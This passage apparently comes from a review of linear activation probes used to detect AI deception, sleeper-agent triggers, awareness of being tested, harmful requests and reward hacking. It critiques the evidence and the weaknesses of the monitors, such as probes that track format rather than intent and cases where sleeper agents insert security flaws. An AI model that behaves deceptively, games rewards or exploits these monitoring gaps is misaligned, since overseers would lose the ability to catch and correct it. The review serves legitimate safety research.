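| Related examples kept apart? | Yes, separate questions | Yes, separate datasets | Yes, separate questions and instructions | Yes, split by source prompt |
| Training examples | 400 questions | About 200 facts, one instruction pair | Not reported for activation probes | 152,980 |
| Dimensions | 5,120 | 3,584 | 5,120 for organisms | 2,048 to 8,192 |
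| Penalty | Not reported | λ = 1, scale unclear | Tuned, values not reported | No weight decay |
| Size of test | Up to 2,000 questions per dataset | 54 to 1,136 replies per dataset | 100 to 190 questions per family of organisms | 700 agent runs per model |
| Null test or baseline | Likely but false answers | Instructions for behaviour that is not deceptive | Same belief given by prompt | Model's own answer |
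| Worked on new kinds of data? | Often | Poorly on average | Poorly on trained lies | Mostly |

The best-supported claim is that a linear probe can distinguish true simple statements from false ones, at least in large models. This holds across many datasets, even for negated statements, where the true statements are less likely text than the false ones. There is also good evidence that activations differ between prompted lies and honest replies, since several methods find this difference in dozens of models.

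The evidence is against a single direction that detects deception in every setting. Changing the wording of one instruction alters the results too much, and probes that do almost perfectly on one dataset can rank the examples in another backwards. The FIBS results suggest that a broad probe with many weights may still work on many kinds of deception, but that would not mean the model represents them all in the same way.

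Claims about finding hidden beliefs are weaker. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident statements about what a model believes. The later median AUROC of 0.908 is encouraging, but a detector with that AUROC may catch only about a third of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The median is also no better than that achieved by the model organisms' own answers.

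Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception, because a model can mislead someone with true statements or by leaving something out. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from what their probes should detect. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) questions the common assumption that finding falsehoods is enough to detect deception. A low score from any of these probes is therefore at most evidence that the model did not knowingly say something false.

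## How well the evidence for other safety probes holds up

Besides lies, researchers train safety probes to detect hidden triggers, a model's awareness of being tested, harmful or high-stakes requests, and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task). The five questions from the previous section apply to these probes too. In these studies, the number of examples often matters less than differences between the two classes other than the one the probe is meant to detect.

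### Hidden triggers

A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its prompt. Anthropic built some that wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tried to predict this behaviour from the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything.

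The difference-of-means probe used only two training texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. At the middle layer of a model equivalent to Claude 2, the probe's direction separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Training on fifty such questions worked about as well as training on one. The training texts mentioned no year or code and had nothing in common with the test prompts, so leakage cannot explain the result.

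Two texts can be enough if the trigger changes the activations much more than anything else does. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best of them reached an AUROC of 0.953, which allows a rough estimate of the signal's size. Suppose that the model has 4,096 dimensions, with equal noise in each, and that the class means are D standard deviations apart. A direction whose cosine with the line between the means is c then has an AUROC of

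Φ(cD/√2).

The best of 1,000 random directions has a cosine of about 3.24/√4,096 ≈ 0.051, so D must be about 47. In the earlier Gaussian example with ‖μ‖ = 2, D was 4.

With a signal this strong, the direction from the two texts could be 86° away from the line between the class means (a cosine of 0.074) and still reach an AUROC of 0.993. The estimate is crude because real noise is uneven, but it fits another of Anthropic's findings. At about 45 per cent of the model's depth, the first principal component of the coding prompts seemed to represent the presence of the trigger.

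Some of the controls were informative. The same method found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so that training must have created the signal. The probe also did not respond to the year 2024 in questions unrelated to code, where the model would behave normally, so it was not just detecting the date.

The control prompts make it less clear what the direction represents. Probes built from questions with ambiguous answers generally did much worse, but those built from factual questions with one obviously false answer reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. The direction may therefore reflect wrong answers more than danger. With such a strong signal, a direction only loosely related to the trigger would be good enough.

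Models with deliberately trained triggers are probably an easy case for probes. Their training repeatedly rewards one sharp switch between two behaviours, which is likely to produce a large, consistent difference in activations. A goal that a model acquired by accident might depend on many weak cues. Anthropic warned that the signal could be strong because of how it inserted the trigger.

Later tests on other kinds of hidden behaviour gave poor results for the concealed beliefs studied by Cooney and colleagues and good results for the side tasks studied by Hollinsworth and colleagues. These studies show that hidden behaviour can be harder to detect, but they don't show that the original result was wrong, because neither repeated the two-text method.

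### Awareness of being tested

If a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this distinction in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Their direction was again a difference of means, computed from 16 contrast pairs in which one prompt suggested a real user and the other suggested an evaluator.

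For the test, they drew 100 prompts from MASK, the honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and repeated the draw ten times. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 for every model. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because even if no layer had any signal, the best of 64 layers would average only about 0.6 on a single test set of this size.

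But the two sets of prompts also differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. MASK prompts often assign the model a role and pressure it to lie, which few ordinary users do. A probe could use these differences to separate the two sets without detecting anything about being tested.

Heidari and colleagues compared their probe with random directions, which had an average AUROC of about 0.5. This control cannot rule out a difference in format between the two classes of prompts. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so the average over random directions is 0.5 however different the prompts are. The narrow spread of the AUROCs around 0.5 adds little evidence. If format moved the class means ten standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions, a probe along the line between the means would separate the classes perfectly, but most random directions would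 still have an AUROC within about 0.05 of 0.5.

They also argue that the direction is unlikely to represent format because the texts in each training pair had the same style and content. This matching makes format a less likely cause, but a direction estimated from 16 pairs in thousands of dimensions is very noisy, and "evaluator" may be associated with formal or exam-like text.

One of the paper's own results suggests that the probe responds to something other than testing. In Nemotron, the 49-billion-parameter model, averaging the probe's score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK from the middle layers onwards. A threshold set on two other benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of common misconceptions, did worse than chance on MASK. Different benchmarks were therefore on opposite sides of ordinary chat, whereas a direction for "this is a test" should have put them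 on the same side.

The probe's scores also correlated only weakly with what the models wrote. Across the six models, the rank correlation between a prompt's score and how strongly the model's text suggested awareness of a test was at most 0.19. In four models, the highest correlation was below that for random directions. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made remarks suggesting such awareness more common in three of the four models tested. Since the training pairs contrasted users with evaluators, this may only show that the direction makes a model more likely to talk about evaluation.

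*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied the format of prompts separately from their source. It trained logistic regression on the 4,096-dimensional activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with standardised inputs and the default penalty, C = 1. The standard training set had 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 real chat messages of similar length. This is about half as many examples as dimensions, so a linear probe could have fitted random labels.

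For the main test, a language model rewrote chat messages as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. A second probe was trained on a balanced dataset that also included these rewritten chats and some conversational prompts from a benchmark. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Standard training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
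| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational prompts from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe's output tracked the question's format almost perfectly. Rewriting chats in an academic tone had practically no effect, so the output depended on the question's layout rather than its formality. Results were similar at every layer listed.

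The model may still represent being tested. A chat message rewritten as a multiple-choice question looks like a test, and a model that can recognise tests might reasonably classify it as one. But the label depends on where the prompt came from, which the model may have no way to detect.

The result does not establish Devbunova's conclusion that balanced training taught the probe the underlying concept. The conversational test prompts were the first lines of dialogues from a single dataset, MuTual, and these lines contain no obvious sign of a test, so the probe may have learned to recognise MuTual. The paper also describes an ordinary 80/20 split and does not mention keeping each chat and its rewritten version on the same side of it. Because the two share content and a label, leakage between the training and test sets could have raised accuracy. Holding out whole benchmarks and whole chat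 collections would test both explanations.

Neither probe classified any of 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench as a test, whereas the probes in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* had consistently flagged safety benchmarks as tests. Such probes evidently give conflicting results on safety tests, where awareness of being tested would matter most.

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) changes the format in the opposite direction. It uses the probe released with that earlier study, has Claude write seven versions of each test prompt in the style of ordinary use, and keeps the version the probe scores as most like ordinary use. A higher score shows the probe responds to wording, but part of any increase comes from picking the highest of seven scores. If the scores varied only by chance, the highest would still be about 1.35 standard deviations above their average.

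### Harmful and high-stakes requests

To build probes for high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 8,000 messages in pairs. Each pair had one high-stakes and one low-stakes message, as similar as the situations allowed. The messages covered four languages, many topics and several lengths and tones. The probes used 8,192-dimensional activations from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so there was about one example per dimension. Early stopping provided some regularisation.

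The average AUROC fell from above 0.99 on new synthetic messages to 0.916 on six outside datasets, such as medical notes and social media posts. The second figure depends little on whether the split kept pairs together, because those texts came from other sources. A classifier based on word frequencies did much worse on the outside data, so the probe must have used more than conspicuous words. Words could still mislead the probe, which flagged a message about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not the same message without the word "emergency".

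McKenzie and colleagues removed the cases that GPT-4o found ambiguous from the outside test, so the AUROC describes performance on relatively clear cases, and the test is easier than real use in that respect. GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data. When McKenzie and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o in 87 per cent of cases and with each other in 78 per cent, so the labels are reasonable.

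Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reported a much less encouraging result in *False Sense of Security*. They trained linear support vector machines to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using at most 500 examples from each dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, that is at most 1,000 examples for 4,096 dimensions. The paper does not report the regularisation penalty. The probes were at least 98.8 per cent accurate on held-out examples from the training datasets, but detected only 0 to 30.5 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

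HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so these figures are detection rates at one threshold. A probe with a badly placed threshold could still rank harmful requests above harmless ones, but the paper's other results make this unlikely for many of the probes. In nine of 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly, a dataset of harmless instructions. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama and one of the training sets, the probe flagged 0.5 per cent of HarmBench and 5.4 per cent of Dolly.

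The training data may explain these reversals. The harmful examples came from collections of questions, and the harmless ones were mostly instructions. HarmBench requests are mostly instructions, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would classify them as harmless.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of wording more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified between 63 and 92 per cent of these harmless texts as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the same texts, the probes classified at least 83 per cent of them as harmless. The probes also misclassified 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

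These controls show that the probes relied on sentence structure and vocabulary. Wang and colleagues call this problem inherent to probing, but the controls don't show that every probe must have it. Logistic regression and a small neural network failed in the same way, but both were trained on the same narrow data. When asked, the language models classified at least 96.5 per cent of the requests correctly, so they could make the distinction that the probes missed.

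Kramár and colleagues used more varied data for their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The harmful examples were requests for help with cyberattacks, written as single messages or spread over several turns. The harmless ones included ordinary traffic and "hard negatives", which are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. The training, validation and test sets had no prompts in common, and the test sets included kinds of prompt that were not in the training set.

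The design of the probe mattered most when a prompt was very long. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of that length, a harmful request of 100 tokens would make up one part in 9,000 of an average over all tokens. A linear probe that used this average missed 99 per cent of the long attacks. Taking the highest score instead produces more false alarms as prompts get longer, because the highest of 100 independent normal scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of a million is 4.9 above it.

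Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Another solution was to train an attention probe, an earlier design, on long prompts. The table compares the two solutions.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
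| Attention, short training prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, long prompts added | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected design, short training prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A better probe design worked nearly as well as better training data, and adding the long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe still missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data contained such attacks. It also missed 42 per cent of attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 and 21 per cent respectively when asked to classify the same prompts.

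Some of these differences are uncertain because the test sets are small. The false-alarm rates on harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which implies a test set of about 61 conversations. The selected probe flagged seven of them, or 11.5 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval for the true rate is about 6 to 22 per cent. Kramár and colleagues compared probe designs by resampling random seeds, which does not account for the uncertainty from small test sets.

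The three studies differ too much to show the separate effects of sample size, design and variety, but each contains a useful comparison. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe averaging over all tokens did best with small training sets, while the attention probe, which has twice as many weights, needed more data to overtake it. Adding 32 examples from the intended use noticeably improved transfer, which suggests that a few such examples can help even when the training set already has thousands of another kind.

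The design of Wang and colleagues' probes may also partly explain why they failed. The probes used only the last token's activation, which was consistently the weakest choice in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison. More examples from the same datasets would probably not have helped much, because they would have had the same link between sentence form and label. Hard negatives break that link. The selected Gemini probe flagged 6.7 per cent of short security questions that resembled attacks, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions with alarming words. The models and questions differ, but better training data probably explains much of the gap.

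### Reward hacking

Of these four uses, reward hacking has the newest probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction that accompanies cheating by AI agents. Goodfire computed the direction as a difference of means over simple, synthetic examples of code. It reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model reading the agent's reasoning misses. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

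Transferring a probe from short synthetic code examples to real agents' transcripts is difficult because a transcript can contain many thousands of tokens of planning, commands and results, and the cheating may occupy only a small part. If the probe works on these transcripts, it cannot depend only on the format of the synthetic examples.

To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well in speed tests, and another described a program that hid information it would need later. These passages support a link with gaming a measure, but they are about cheating, and detecting that topic is different from detecting the act. An agent might discuss hidden tests because it has decided not to look at them, or because it is checking another agent's work. Honest runs like these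 would be the best negative examples, for the same reason that legitimate security questions were for Gemini.

Frequent cheating also makes the probes harder to evaluate. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on which of three models and three benchmarks it used. At 96 per cent, a detector that flagged every run would almost always be right. A sample of 100 runs would contain only about four honest ones, so a useless probe could have an AUROC anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.79 by chance. Reliable figures require many honest runs, preferably on the same tasks as the cheating runs.

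The rates depend on a broad definition of reward hacking. Goodfire's examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory. These are not equally serious, and a stricter definition would change how some runs are labelled. Independent labels are particularly important for the claim that the probes catch what other monitors miss, because when a probe flags a run that a monitor passed, neither can be used to establish which is right.

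### Ranking the four uses

The table brings together the main evidence on each use.

| Study | Training data | Penalty | Null test or comparison | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | About 8,000 messages, d = 8,192 | Early stopping | Word frequencies | AUROC 0.916 |
| Wang and colleagues | At most 1,000 requests | Not reported | Harmless text with the same structure | 0–30.5% of HarmBench detected |
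| Kramár and colleagues | Attacks, ordinary traffic and hard negatives | 1,000 training passes with AdamW | Language models as classifiers | 58–98% of attacks detected, depending on type |
| Anthropic | 2 texts | None | Model without a trigger, random directions | AUROC 0.993 |
| Goodfire | Synthetic code examples | None | Monitor that reads the reasoning | Reported to generalise to agents |
| Heidari and colleagues | 16 pairs | None | Random directions | AUROC above 0.7 at best layer |
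| Devbunova | 2,152 prompts, d = 4,096 | C = 1 | Chats in benchmark format | 94.5% of these chats misclassified |

Probes for harmful or high-stakes requests have the strongest support. Two teams tested them on varied data from outside the training set, and Google has found them useful enough to deploy. The failures that Wang and colleagues report also show which training data to avoid. The evidence supports using these probes only as a first filter, because many attacks still get through. Under a strict limit on false alarms, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe missed most high-stakes conversations.

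Probes for hidden triggers have the second-strongest evidence. It is very good for the models that Anthropic built, since the same method worked with several triggers, training methods and kinds of bad behaviour, and found nothing in a model without a trigger. It ranks second rather than first because the triggers were all inserted deliberately, which probably made the signal unusually strong.

I would provisionally rank reward hacking third. Probes for it reportedly transfer from synthetic code to real agents, which is promising, and the behaviour is common enough to collect large test sets. But the evidence so far comes from a company that sells such tools, and its examples do not show whether the probes detect cheating or just text about cheating.

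Probes for test awareness have the weakest support. They can separate benchmark prompts from ordinary chat, but this does not show that they detect whether a model believes it is being tested. When Devbunova changed the format of the prompts and kept the source the same, the standard probe's output changed with the format. In one model that Heidari and colleagues studied, different benchmarks fell on opposite sides of ordinary chat. A convincing test would use identical requests and vary only the evidence about whether the answer will be used or graded. Some of that evidence would take forms that were not in the training data.
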